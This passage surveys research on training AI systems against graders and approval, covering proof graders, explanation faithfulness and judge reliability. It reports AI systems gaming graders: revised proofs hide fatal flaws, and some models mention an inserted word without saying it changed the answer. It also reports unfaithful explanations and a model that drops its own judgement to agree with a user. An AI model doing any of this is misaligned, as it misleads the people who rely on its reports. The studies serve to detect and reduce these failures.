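Ma and colleagues directly measured how closely automatic graders match experts. They collected 145 problems from six competitions and had three language models each write a proof for every problem, for a total of 435 proofs. Experts marked each proof from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme for each problem that a language model had drafted from the reference solution. When two experts marked the same proof, their scores were within one point of each other 87.5 per cent of the time. The experts could also consult an AI-generated judgement, which may have raised their agreement. Even so, they seem to share a standard more than the judges of GPT-3's commonsense explanations did.

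The researchers' grader, ProofGrader, gives OpenAI's o3 model the proof, the reference solution and the marking scheme. The model marks the proof five times, and the grader takes the median. These marks differed from the expert's by 0.93 points on average, and 77.7 per cent were within one point.

The reference solution and marking scheme matter a great deal. Without either, a single marking by o3 was off by 1.68 points on average, and fewer than half its marks fell within one point. It was too generous to weak proofs in particular, giving those that deserved 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. So a grader may do well on problems that someone has already solved and much worse on open ones, which have neither a reference solution nor a scheme.

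Ma and colleagues also tested how well ProofGrader could pick the best proof from a set. They had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 recent problems, and experts marked all 464. The proofs that ProofGrader picked averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for the best proof available and 2.48 for the picks of a grader that only marked proofs correct or incorrect. The second grader did badly because it couldn't rank proofs that received the same mark. Ma and colleagues did not use ProofGrader to train a generator.

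### Choosing a grader for training

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used a grader's marks to train a proof generator with only four billion parameters. Each training step required marks for about a thousand proofs, so the grader had to be fast as well as accurate.

Qu and colleagues first compared grading instructions on 438 human-marked solutions to 22 problems. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem, so only the differences between their marks matter. The researchers therefore subtracted the average mark for each problem before comparing the grader with people. If people give three proofs 7, 3 and 2 points and the grader gives them 5, 1 and 0, the error is zero, because both place the proofs 3 points above, 1 below and 2 below their own average. Marks that are accurate only relative to an average suit training but, like scores learned only from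 comparisons, don't show whether a proof is good enough.

The strictest of five sets of instructions had the lowest average error, 1.21, while the other four had errors between 1.36 and 1.57. The strictest set required the grader to follow the marking scheme closely and reject solutions that departed from it. The researchers then tested models of different sizes on proofs more like those that would come up in training. A model with 20 billion parameters did almost as well as one with 120 billion, with errors of 1.19 and 1.16, so they chose the smaller one. The reference marks in this second test came from Gemini 3 Pro, not people, so the test measured agreement between models.

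The generator first learned to imitate proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2. Further training on the grader's marks raised its score on Ma and colleagues' problems from 33.3 to 44.9 per cent. Its score on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, rose only from 39.5 to 40.0 per cent.

Gemini 3 Pro marked these proofs too, so the researchers had an experienced evaluator from their own team look for signs that the generator had learned to exploit the grader. The evaluator agreed with Gemini on most of the sampled problems and found it slightly too generous on some. The two differed substantially in only one case, over a long calculation that the evaluator judged wrong. This is encouraging, but the sample was small, the training was fairly short, and a stronger generator might still learn to exploit the grader.

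### Polished proofs with fatal gaps

The main objection is that graders can accept a proof that looks right but is wrong. ProofGrader's marks were more than a point too high in 10.8 per cent of cases and more than a point too low in 12.2 per cent. Ma and colleagues examined 50 of its worst disagreements with experts. Some of the overrated proofs followed the structure of the marking scheme, with the expected lemmas and sections, but relied on a false central claim. Others used impressive techniques without checking that they applied.

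One proof depended on a certain expression never being negative. Simple counterexamples show that it can be, which invalidates the whole proof, but ProofGrader treated the claim as merely lacking justification. On a Putnam problem, o3 gave a proof full marks without a marking scheme but one point with it. Of the 20 proofs on which o3's marks changed most when it got the extra material, 16 combined a sophisticated presentation with a fundamental error.

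Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* that this weakness gets worse when a solver keeps revising its proof in response to a grader. The revisions can remove everything the grader objects to but leave the fatal flaw, until both models are in what the paper calls a "cognitive well", where they treat a wrong proof as essentially correct. This requires no training, because the proof can adapt to the grader within a single problem.

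Dang and colleagues' main example is a pipeline by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, which submits a proof only after its own grader has accepted it five times in a row. They cite a test in which the pipeline produced proofs that passed this check for 28 of 30 hard problems, but most of the proofs were completely wrong. In their own single run, however, the pipeline gave up on 15 problems, solved 14 according to an outside grader, and submitted one wrong proof.

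That wrong proof included a statement that the solver had proved two partial results but had not found a complete solution. When Dang and colleagues ran the grader on the proof 20 more times, it accepted the proof six times. After they deleted the statement, the grader never accepted it. The statement seems to have led the grader to check whether the partial results were true instead of whether they solved the problem. At the original acceptance rate, such a proof would pass five times in a row only about once in 400 attempts, but the pipeline makes a great many attempts.

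### Checking claims away from the proof

Dang and colleagues' remedy is to test doubtful claims separately from the proof. Their pipeline starts with four candidate proofs and a deliberately harsh grader, and accepts a proof only if it gets full marks three times. If none does, a model picks out the unproved claims that the best attempts depend on. Fresh copies of the solver receive each claim as a new problem, without the proof it came from, and try both to prove and to disprove it. The next round of solvers can use any claim that a copy proves and the negation of any claim that a copy disproves. One solver in each round starts from scratch, in case the others are stuck on the same bad idea.

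A solver looking for a counterexample to the proof's assumption that an expression is never negative might find one quickly, but a grader reading the full proof has less reason to look.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full pipeline scored 55 per cent on the 30 hard problems. Without the separate testing of claims, it scored 34.3 per cent even with ample computing power, so more attempts alone do not explain the gain. On one problem, the version without this step ended with a completely wrong proof that its own grader scored 6 out of 7, while the full version reached a correct one. With the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, the pipeline scored 87.6 per cent at about $9 a problem. DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 61.9 per cent on the same set, at an estimated cost of up to $3,000 a problem.

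The evidence for why the remedy works is weaker. Dang and colleagues had the solver try to settle each of 73 claims twice, once without the earlier failed proof attempts and once with them. According to the pipeline's own grader, it settled 30 claims without the attempts and 25 with them. But it settled only 10 both times, which suggests that chance played a large part. They also acknowledge that longer prompts may hurt performance whatever they contain.

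A grader's average agreement with experts is a poor guide to whether it is safe to optimise against. On 1,000 proofs that people had marked, the harsh grader agreed with the human marks much less often than a standard grader that had the reference solution, but it accepted fewer bad proofs. It gave at least 6 points to 17.2 per cent of the proofs that deserved 5 or fewer, compared with 31.7 per cent for the standard grader. It also undermarked 26.1 per cent of the good proofs, compared with 6.2 per cent. Undermarking does less harm in the pipeline, which makes another attempt after rejecting a good proof but stops searching after accepting a bad one. When Dang and colleagues gave the harsh grader sample solutions, its marks moved closer to the human ones, but it let more wrong proofs through and became less useful in the pipeline.

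### When experts miss the error

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, reduce false acceptances by checking a proof several times and rejecting it if any check finds a flaw. Majority voting hardly helps, because most checks miss a subtle error and the proof still passes. Their best version checks the whole proof first, then halves and quarters of it. With GPT-5-mini as the checker, this cut the false acceptance rate on 300 olympiad-style proofs from about 32 to 16 per cent, but the share of correct proofs accepted also fell, from 92 to 86 per cent.

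Some of those "correct" proofs were wrong. Huang and colleagues examined proofs that experts had given full marks but a model had rejected. In eight of ten such rejections by Gemini 3 Pro, the model had found a critical error that the experts had missed. GPT-5 had found a critical error in nine of 20, and another nine had minor faults. Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, had found a critical error in only one of 20, and its rejections were usually mistaken. So even in mathematics, an expert's verdict is not the same as the proof's correctness. But because the whole argument is written out, someone can point to the faulty line and the experts can correct their label.

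Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, select solutions for training with a checker that compares the final write-up with a reference solution. The checker is not given the reasoning that led to the write-up, so a solution cannot pass because of an argument it leaves out. A solution enters the training data only if several separate verdicts all agree.

Approval is a sound target when the page contains everything that makes the output right or wrong, judges can check each step, and wrong outputs rarely pass even after the generator has adapted to the grader. Competition proofs with good marking schemes come close to meeting these conditions. The nurse's loan explanation does not, because even a careful judge could not tell from it what the bank's scoring model did.

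## The view that explanations should be trained on tests, not approval

Some researchers think models that explain their own answers should be rewarded when their explanations pass tests, not when readers approve of them. For example, the bank could rerun the nurse's application with a longer stay at her address. If the decision changes, the bank could check whether the explanation for refusing her mentions how long she has lived there.

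Proponents of this view argue that someone who only reads an explanation, however expert, can judge whether it is plausible but not whether it is faithful, because faithfulness depends on how the model made the decision. Suppose two banks refuse the same application, one because the applicant moved recently and the other because her income is too low, and both send her the same letter citing her income. Only the second bank's letter is faithful, but a reader has to judge both letters the same way, and an approval model has to give them the same score, because they are identical.

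### Explanations that persuade

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation matches the model as closely as its format allows, while a persuasive one gives up some accuracy to suit the reader, for instance by being shorter or by fitting what the reader already expects. Some persuasion is useful, since nobody can follow a decision tree with forty levels of questions, however accurate it is. But people trust explanations that match their expectations. When those expectations are wrong, human ratings can favour an explanation that shares the reader's mistake over one that matches the model. For example, a reader who expects banks to refuse people over income might prefer an explanation that cites income, even if the model relied on something else.

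Herman also expected the bias to spread through the field, because researchers publish and imitate the methods that people rate highly. One proposed remedy has two steps. Developers would first build the most accurate explanation the format allows and compare it with the model automatically. Only then would they adapt it to its readers, for example by cutting the tree from forty levels to ten. The paper contains no experiments, but the proposal does reveal a drawback of training on approval, which is that developers who do both steps at once never learn how much accuracy they gave up for readability.

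Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, go further and call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. A person who asks why a model made a decision wants to understand the decision, but a model trained for plausibility learns to make a good case for it. This does most harm when the decision is wrong, because an accurate explanation would let the reader notice the mistake and a plausible one hides it. Jacovi and Goldberg compare the difference between the two to that between an innocent mistake and a deliberate lie.

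Their example is a system that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. One part selects a few words from the review, and another classifies the review from those words alone. An invented review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and says the writer was only disappointed that it was so short. Suppose "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review in the training data than "disappointed", so that changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would turn the system's answer from negative to positive. If developers trained the first part to select the words people would select, it will select "disappointed", because people avoid justifying a verdict by citing a country. The explanation is faithful in a narrow sense, since the second part received nothing else, but it leaves out that "Iran" had already determined the answer.

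Jacovi and Goldberg found signs that something similar can happen in real systems. They tried to predict the systems' decisions using only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews this worked 69 per cent of the time for one system and 54 per cent for another, where guessing would give 50. They point out that this doesn't prove the systems relied on the positions.

Whether the charge of lying is fair depends on how a developer presents the explanation. A bank that gave the sentence about income as a common reason for refusals, rather than the reason for this one, wouldn't deceive anyone, but it also wouldn't satisfy someone who had asked about her own case.

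### Predicting the model's other answers

Readers can't see whether an explanation is faithful, but they can use it to predict the model's behaviour and then check the prediction. Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers to related inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can. A reader would expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

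In a subtler case, GPT-4 answered that a BLT, a bacon sandwich, would be hard to find in Casablanca because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't often eat pork. Readers would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that it was not hard to find there. The explanation had no factual errors, so a judge checking the facts would have had no reason to reject it.

To measure this, Chen and colleagues had language models write ten related questions for each explanation. People then decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. The researchers dropped the questions for which it implied nothing and put the rest to the model:

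precision = (answers that matched the reader's prediction) / (questions with a prediction)

On yes/no questions, precision was about 77 per cent for GPT-3.5 and between 81 and 84 per cent for GPT-4. When the researchers made a model defend the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent. In the GPT-3 study described earlier, judges found explanations of unchosen answers as acceptable as explanations of chosen ones. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the unchosen answers were right in that study and wrong in this one. But the prediction test can evidently detect an explanation that is unrelated to how the model answers.

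Chen and colleagues then tested whether more plausible explanations were also more precise. They collected four explanations for each question by prompting two models in two ways each, and had people rate each one's plausibility. Within these sets of four, plausibility and precision correlated at 0.012. Careless rating can't account for a figure that low, since the raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.388.

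They concluded that training on human feedback may not make explanations more precise. They inferred this from the correlation and did no such training. A correlation near zero also suggests only that approval doesn't favour faithful explanations, which is a weaker claim than that it favours unfaithful ones. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested successive versions of an open model called Olmo 3 and found signs that its explanations became more faithful during post-training. Developers usually use human preferences alongside other methods at that stage, so the result doesn't show which method helped.

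### How much an explanation adds

A reader who predicts 80 per cent of a model's answers might have predicted most of them without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues therefore have language models make each prediction twice, once without the explanation and once with it. They report the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

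If predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 80 per cent with it, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or a third. An explanation that misleads them produces a negative gain.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly from real records such as those of heart patients and bank customers. The two cases in a pair usually differed in at most two features. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent. But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictor models got the answer wrong.

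GPT-5.2 gave one such explanation when it faced a dilemma in which going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It went straight, and explained that since the numbers were equal, it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. Many readers would accept the stated principle, but the model didn't follow it.

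Another of their experiments raises a problem for the test itself. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations were consistently better, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. But the difference was small. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 per cent with its own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the replacements, and the gap was smaller still for the other four families. Explanations from a model with no access to how the answer was produced therefore achieved roughly nine tenths of the gain. When a model reasons much as others would, a merely plausible explanation does well on this test too.

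The score also depends on who makes the predictions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language model by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one, which could already predict many answers without them, by about 15. People also predicted better with explanations. The gains also varied with the kind of related question. Replacing a key word with a near synonym often produced the largest gain for the weaker model, while changing "all" to "some" was among the changes that helped the stronger one most. Two laboratories using different predictors or questions could therefore reach different conclusions about the same explanations.

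### Training on predictions

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to pass the prediction test. The model received a multiple-choice question containing a cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours one answer. A second model, the simulator, read the reasoning and predicted what the first would have answered without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to be open about the cue, making up to ten attempts to get a correct prediction. Training then made the successful versions more likely and the misleading originals less likely.

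In one test, a user asked whether it had been wrong to eat the last donut, which her husband was saving for the morning, and added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her, noting her opinion in its reasoning but justifying its answer on the ground that eating the donut was only a minor matter. After training, the model reasoned that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally call this unacceptable, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and agreed with her anyway. The answer is no better than before, but the reader can now see why the model gave it. A judge who graded that reasoning for quality would probably have marked it down.

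On one dataset the simulator had caught 12 per cent of the cases in which a cue changed the answer, and after training it caught 87 per cent, with false alarms in fewer than 3 per cent of the other cases. Hase and Potts combine the two kinds of accuracy in one score:

score = √(share of real influences caught × share of other cases correctly left alone)

It rose by 31 to 48 points on the four main datasets. Asking the model to be faithful, or even describing the test to it, helped much less.

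The gains were far smaller when the related input was a new question instead of the same question without its cue. The simulator's accuracy on new questions improved by about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets the improvement came from changes in the model's answers, not from its reasoning. Training on either kind of input didn't help with the other. Training on cues also barely helped with cues against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. The score for these rose from 53 to 57, compared with 34 to 72 for cues in favour of an answer. The models seem to have learned to report a particular kind of influence, and Hase and Potts suggest that broader faithfulness may need a wide variety of training data.

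Training on the normalised gain alone could also reward models for being hard to predict without an explanation. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training a model to follow its own stated rules. After training, predictors without access to the rules guessed the model's behaviour correctly 78.5 per cent of the time, up from 73.0, which left less for the explanation to add. If predictors with access to the rules were right 82 per cent of the time both before and after training, the normalised gain would fall from 33 to 16 per cent, even though neither group's predictions had become less accurate.

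### Inserting a word

Another approach uses a counterfactual test, which needs no reader. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, insert something into a question, check whether the model's answer changes, and reward the model for mentioning the insertion if and only if the answer changed.

They illustrate it with an example in which Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. A model is asked why, and chooses "to be helpful" over "to take credit". If adding the word "secretly" to the question makes the model switch to "to take credit", that word must have caused the switch, since nothing else changed. A faithful explanation would mention the secrecy, perhaps as a sign of a selfish motive. An explanation that mentioned only the colleague's report would leave out the reason the answer changed.

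Influence, I, is 1 if the insertion changes the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Mention, M, is 1 if the explanation of the new answer refers to the insertion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is 1 when I and M are equal, and 0 otherwise.

| Answer once the question says "secretly" | Does the explanation mention "secretly"? | I | M | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To take credit | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| To take credit | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |
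| To be helpful | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| To be helpful | No | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Without the last two rows, a model could earn full reward by mentioning every word in the question. Cheah and colleagues also balanced the data so that half the insertions changed the answer. A model that always or never mentions the insertion therefore earns an average reward of 0.5.

To score a whole dataset they use Phi-CCT, the correlation between influence and mention. Let a be the number of influential insertions that the explanations mention and b the number they omit, and let c and d be the same counts for insertions without influence. Then

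Phi-CCT = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

A model that mentions 83 of 100 influential insertions and 17 of 100 non-influential ones scores 0.66. A model that mentions insertions at random scores about 0, and one that mentions every influential insertion and no others scores 1.

The researchers trained two small eight-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. They altered questions by inserting either single words, placed where the grammar allowed, or opinions in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is C". For each altered question, the model wrote 16 explanations, and training favoured those with above-average reward. The held-out tasks were question sets not used in training.

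| Model and insertion | Familiar tasks, before → after | Held-out tasks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, opinions | 0.04 → 0.664 | 0.01 → 0.246 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.06 → 0.607 | 0.05 → 0.691 |
| Llama, words | 0.05 → 0.536 | −0.07 → 0.070 |
| Qwen, words | 0.21 → 0.404 | 0.07 → 0.093 |

The training clearly worked on familiar tasks. The score of 0.691 on held-out tasks is striking, but is the best of four results. Llama kept much less of its improvement with opinions, and for single words neither model scored clearly above zero on held-out tasks.

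Cheah and colleagues also tried supervised training, teaching models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to detect many influences of the kind they had trained on. But when they explained their answers, they still left these influences out, and often wrote that the inserted word had made no difference. Recognising an influence and stating it seem to be separate skills, and only the reward for mentioning influences taught the models to state them.

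Training on one kind of insertion did little to improve scores on the other. Llama trained on inserted opinions scored 0.178 on inserted words, up from 0.048. When trained on inserted words, it scored 0.057 on inserted opinions, barely up from 0.038. (The paper's discussion attributes the 0.178 to training on words, which contradicts its results table.) Qwen showed almost no transfer in either direction on the familiar tasks. A model that had learned the general rule "mention whatever changed my answer" should have done much better.

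### How models could pass without being faithful

Cheah and colleagues looked for two ways of gaming the reward. A model might write less, so that it seldom mentions anything by accident, or copy chunks of the question, so that the inserted word is bound to appear. They found no significant rise in copying, but explanations did get shorter, especially when the model mentioned no influence. The researchers see this as a cautious strategy that improves precision but may leave out context that people need. Training doesn't always shorten explanations. In Hase and Potts's experiment, reinforcement learning lengthened the reasoning from 137 to 187 words on average, while rewriting left its length almost unchanged.

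Neither check would catch a model that mentions the inserted word without saying how it affected the answer. In one of the paper's sample outputs, the question is what Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions, will want to do next. The researchers inserted the odd word "tutorially" into the option about giving directions in an organised fashion, and the model switched to the option about making sure the directions were accurate. It explained that Remy would not worry about whether the directions were accurate or organised in a "tutorially" fashion. This explanation contradicts the model's answer and leaves out the word's effect on it, but it earned full reward because it contained the word. The detector also misses paraphrases, because it looks for forms of the inserted word. An explanation that Jordan had hidden the extra work would count as not mentioning "secretly".

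Another problem is that the researchers measured influence only once, on the untrained model. Training can change which insertions sway a model, so the trained model may have learned to report what used to influence it. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain could come from the model's decisions drifting towards the old labels, but they didn't measure that drift. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) offers some reassurance. In a different experiment, a model trained on a fixed set of explanations of an earlier model's behaviour explained its own behaviour better than the earlier model's.

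### What testing one change can miss

Mayne and colleagues criticise tests that vary one thing at a time, because a model's reasons often work in combination. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has moved recently or missed a payment, and an applicant has done both. Changing either fact alone would not reverse the refusal, so the test would count neither as an influence and would reward an explanation for omitting both. Changing both facts at once would reveal their influence, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of facts, and someone has to choose which to try.

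Any test of this kind also covers only inputs and answers. Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out in their earlier paper that such tests rely on the assumption that two models with the same answers must have the same reasoning. A model that looks numbers up in a list of primes and one that tries every divisor could give identical answers to every question in a test. The explanation "no smaller number divides it" would help a reader predict both equally well, but it would be faithful to only one. Tests therefore don't fully solve the problem of the two identical letters. They do reduce it, because changing the applicant's address would make the two banks in that example give different answers.

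Jacovi and Goldberg didn't expect any explanation to pass every test, since an explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong about it somewhere. They proposed asking how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs. Normalised gain and Phi-CCT both measure the degree of faithfulness, but only on average. The paper that introduced normalised gain warns that it may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

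Developers can also combine approval and tests, for instance by giving the approval model information about what caused the answer. But the case against using approval alone to train for faithfulness is strong. Developers only need to be able to rerun the model to test an explanation, and even a narrow test measures something that no reader can judge from the explanation's text. Experiments so far give less support to the idea that training on a narrow test makes explanations faithful in general.

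### A mathematical definition of explanation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried to define a good explanation mathematically, so that nobody has to find it convincing. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, an explanation is a set of patterns in a network's structure. Its score is the surprise of the explanation plus the surprise that remains given the explanation, both in bits, and lower is better. The post works through a circuit of logic gates with eight true-or-false inputs that always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs contributes one bit, for a total of 256. The last gate outputs TRUE if either of its inputs is TRUE, which happens three quarters of the time if those inputs are random. Pointing this out adds 1 bit but lowers the total to about 107. A full explanation adds that one half of the circuit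 is the exact negation of the other. It takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise, because either a statement or its negation is always true. Software could in principle search for the explanation with the lowest total. When ARC wrote the post, it had produced such an explanation for a small neural network but was still seeking methods for finding them in large ones. The explanation would also be mathematical, so the nurse would still need someone to put it into words.

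## The view that the judging should be improved

Other researchers would keep approval as the target but change the conditions under which people give it. The judges who labelled GPT-3's commonsense explanations spent less than 40 seconds on each batch of five. The reader who accepted the bank's letter about the nurse's income had never seen how the scoring model worked. Their verdicts are weak evidence of what they would decide if they had an hour and the relevant facts.

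This view is strongest where no test exists. A bank can rerun a loan application with a different address, but there is no similar way to find out whether a research plan was worth following. Tests also depend on judgement, since a reader had to see that the explanation about Remy didn't deserve its full reward.

### How firm the verdicts are

Psychologists have found that people who choose between two photographs of faces often don't notice when an experimenter secretly swaps their choice for the other one. Many then explain in detail why they prefer the face they rejected. This is called choice blindness, and Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for it in the kind of work that produces judgement labels. Fifty crowdworkers each read 20 pairs of chatbot replies and picked the better reply in each pair. For ten of the pairs, they then saw one reply, presented as their choice, and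 were asked to justify choosing it. In four of these ten cases, it was the reply they had rejected.

The workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 per cent, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One worker chose a reply that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the worker praised its "specific and accurate information".

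Some workers noticed more than they reported. In about a third of the swaps, their reasons fitted the reply they had originally chosen rather than the one on the screen. Nine workers who had never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Ordinary labelling also involves no swaps, so it records the reply the worker picked. But the result suggests that many of these preferences were weak. The same workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

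Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for judges who contradicted themselves in two public collections of ratings. One judge had rated the same exchange, in which a user writes "Hello" and a chatbot offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another, rating how harmful requests were, gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different words. When the same person rated two requests with equivalent meanings, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases.

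These contradictions matter more because they skew the ratings in one direction instead of cancelling out. The less consistent half of the judges rated requests an average of 13 points less harmful than the other half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent judges, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of the requests.

The new verdicts may still be wrong. A judge who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent, so selecting consistent judges may partly mean selecting severe ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering judges this way would produce a better reward model. They also point out that consistency checks can't detect a judge who consistently misunderstands the question, for example by taking "helpful" to mean "informative". Similarly, a judge of explanations who always takes "good" to mean "convincing"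 would pass these checks.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Random error and shared bias need different remedies. Random errors, such as those caused by lapses of attention, vary from judge to judge. Shared bias pushes most judges towards the same wrong verdict, as when readers expect banks to refuse people because of their income.

Suppose each judge has a 70 per cent chance of being right about an ordinary explanation, independently of the others. If three judges vote, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

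0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

Now suppose one explanation in five is misleading, like the two in the nurse's case, and each judge has a 30 per cent chance of judging a misleading explanation correctly. The table shows how often the majority is right.

| Judges voting | Ordinary explanations | Misleading explanations | All explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| 3 | 78% | 22% | 67% |
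| 9 | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| 25 | 98% | 2% | 79% |

Adding judges steadily raises the panel's overall accuracy, but never above 80 per cent, and makes it less accurate on misleading explanations. With 25 judges, the panel is almost always wrong about the misleading explanations, most often by 18 votes to 7. It is usually right about ordinary explanations by the same margin, so the level of agreement among judges doesn't reveal the errors.

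Wu found a similar difference when training approval models after deliberately making some of the labels wrong. Flipping a random 30 per cent of the labels lowered a small model's accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points, but flipping the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs closest in score nearly destroyed what the model had learned. Random flips are spread over all kinds of pairs, so correct labels still outnumber wrong ones within each kind, but when the flips all fall on close pairs, those pairs have no correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones.

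Even randomly flipped labels do damage that developers could easily miss. When 30 per cent of labels were flipped, the gap between the model's scores for better and worse replies shrank by more than half, while its accuracy barely changed. Wu chose the error rates, so the experiment doesn't show how many labels are wrong in practice.

Replacing people with language models doesn't remove the instability. Wu had fifteen models choose between replies and then told them, falsely, that they had picked the other one. Nine of them almost always corrected the mistake, but some did so by looking back at their own written reasons. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 1.5 per cent of the false claims when it could see its reasons and 51.7 per cent when it couldn't. When a user pressed the models to reconsider a choice, without misreporting it, the typical model gave in 91 per cent of the time.

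### Experts who talk it over

If hasty verdicts are the problem, experts who have time to discuss their disagreements should do better. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE* by having researchers judge proposals for AI safety research, a task with no answer key. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote 135 proposals. Four researchers from a group of ten scored each proposal alone, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the pair they had not talked to.

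Before the discussions, the researchers agreed 53 per cent of the time, which is little better than chance. Afterwards, they agreed 68 per cent of the time when the researcher reported strong confidence. Most of this improvement came from counting only the strongly confident verdicts, which meant discarding more than four fifths of the comparisons. Such verdicts had already matched 59 per cent of the time before the discussions, and agreement across all levels of confidence was no higher afterwards, at 49 per cent.

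Recordings of the discussions suggest why talking doesn't resolve every disagreement. In 17 per cent of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can fix both. But 23 per cent came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. An experiment might settle a dispute about a technique, but rereading the proposal won't. Differences in the weight researchers gave to importance, novelty and feasibility caused 21 per cent.

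For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other experts would agree with these labels 77 per cent of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent. The best language model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60 per cent of the labels, and most of the other models scored near chance.

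Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues report that both scored near chance on this benchmark. The benchmark is so small that each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, which makes it hard to rank the models.

The models had difficulty partly because they focused on how well each proposal answered a question about AI safety, although the instructions told judges not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 also did better, with 69 per cent accuracy, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

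A low score here doesn't prove that a model judges research badly, because the labels are experts' judgments and could be wrong. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the experts had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. Giving them more time would mean fewer labels for the same money. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes whether that trade-off is worthwhile in its list of open research questions.

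Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, scored research skill by results rather than verdicts. Language models and 24 human experts designed experiments for eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent carried out the models' designs. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing time for experiments as the best human attempts to reach the same score. This doesn't contradict the *TASTE* result, because designing experiments for a given problem is a different skill from choosing which proposal to pursue. It does show that models can do well at a part of research that is scored by outcomes.

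### Christiano's question

More time won't help a judge who lacks the knowledge to understand the subject. Paul Christiano, first author on the backflip paper, asked in the Arbital essay *Human arguments and AI control* whether such a judge could still reach the right answer with help from experts who don't care whether it is right. The essay starts from a proposal to define an action as good to the extent that a person would judge it good after hearing a detailed explanation of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. An AI system trained to be as compelling as possible would write the explanation.

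This only works if people can tell good actions from bad ones by their most persuasive explanations. Christiano proposed testing that with human experiments. For example, an undergraduate with little time and no knowledge of the field might have to predict the result of a new physics experiment with help from several physicists. The physicists care only about their pay, not about the student or the truth, but the student decides what they get paid for. The experiment would test whether the student can set the payments so that the answer is nearly as good as the one the physicists would give if they cared.

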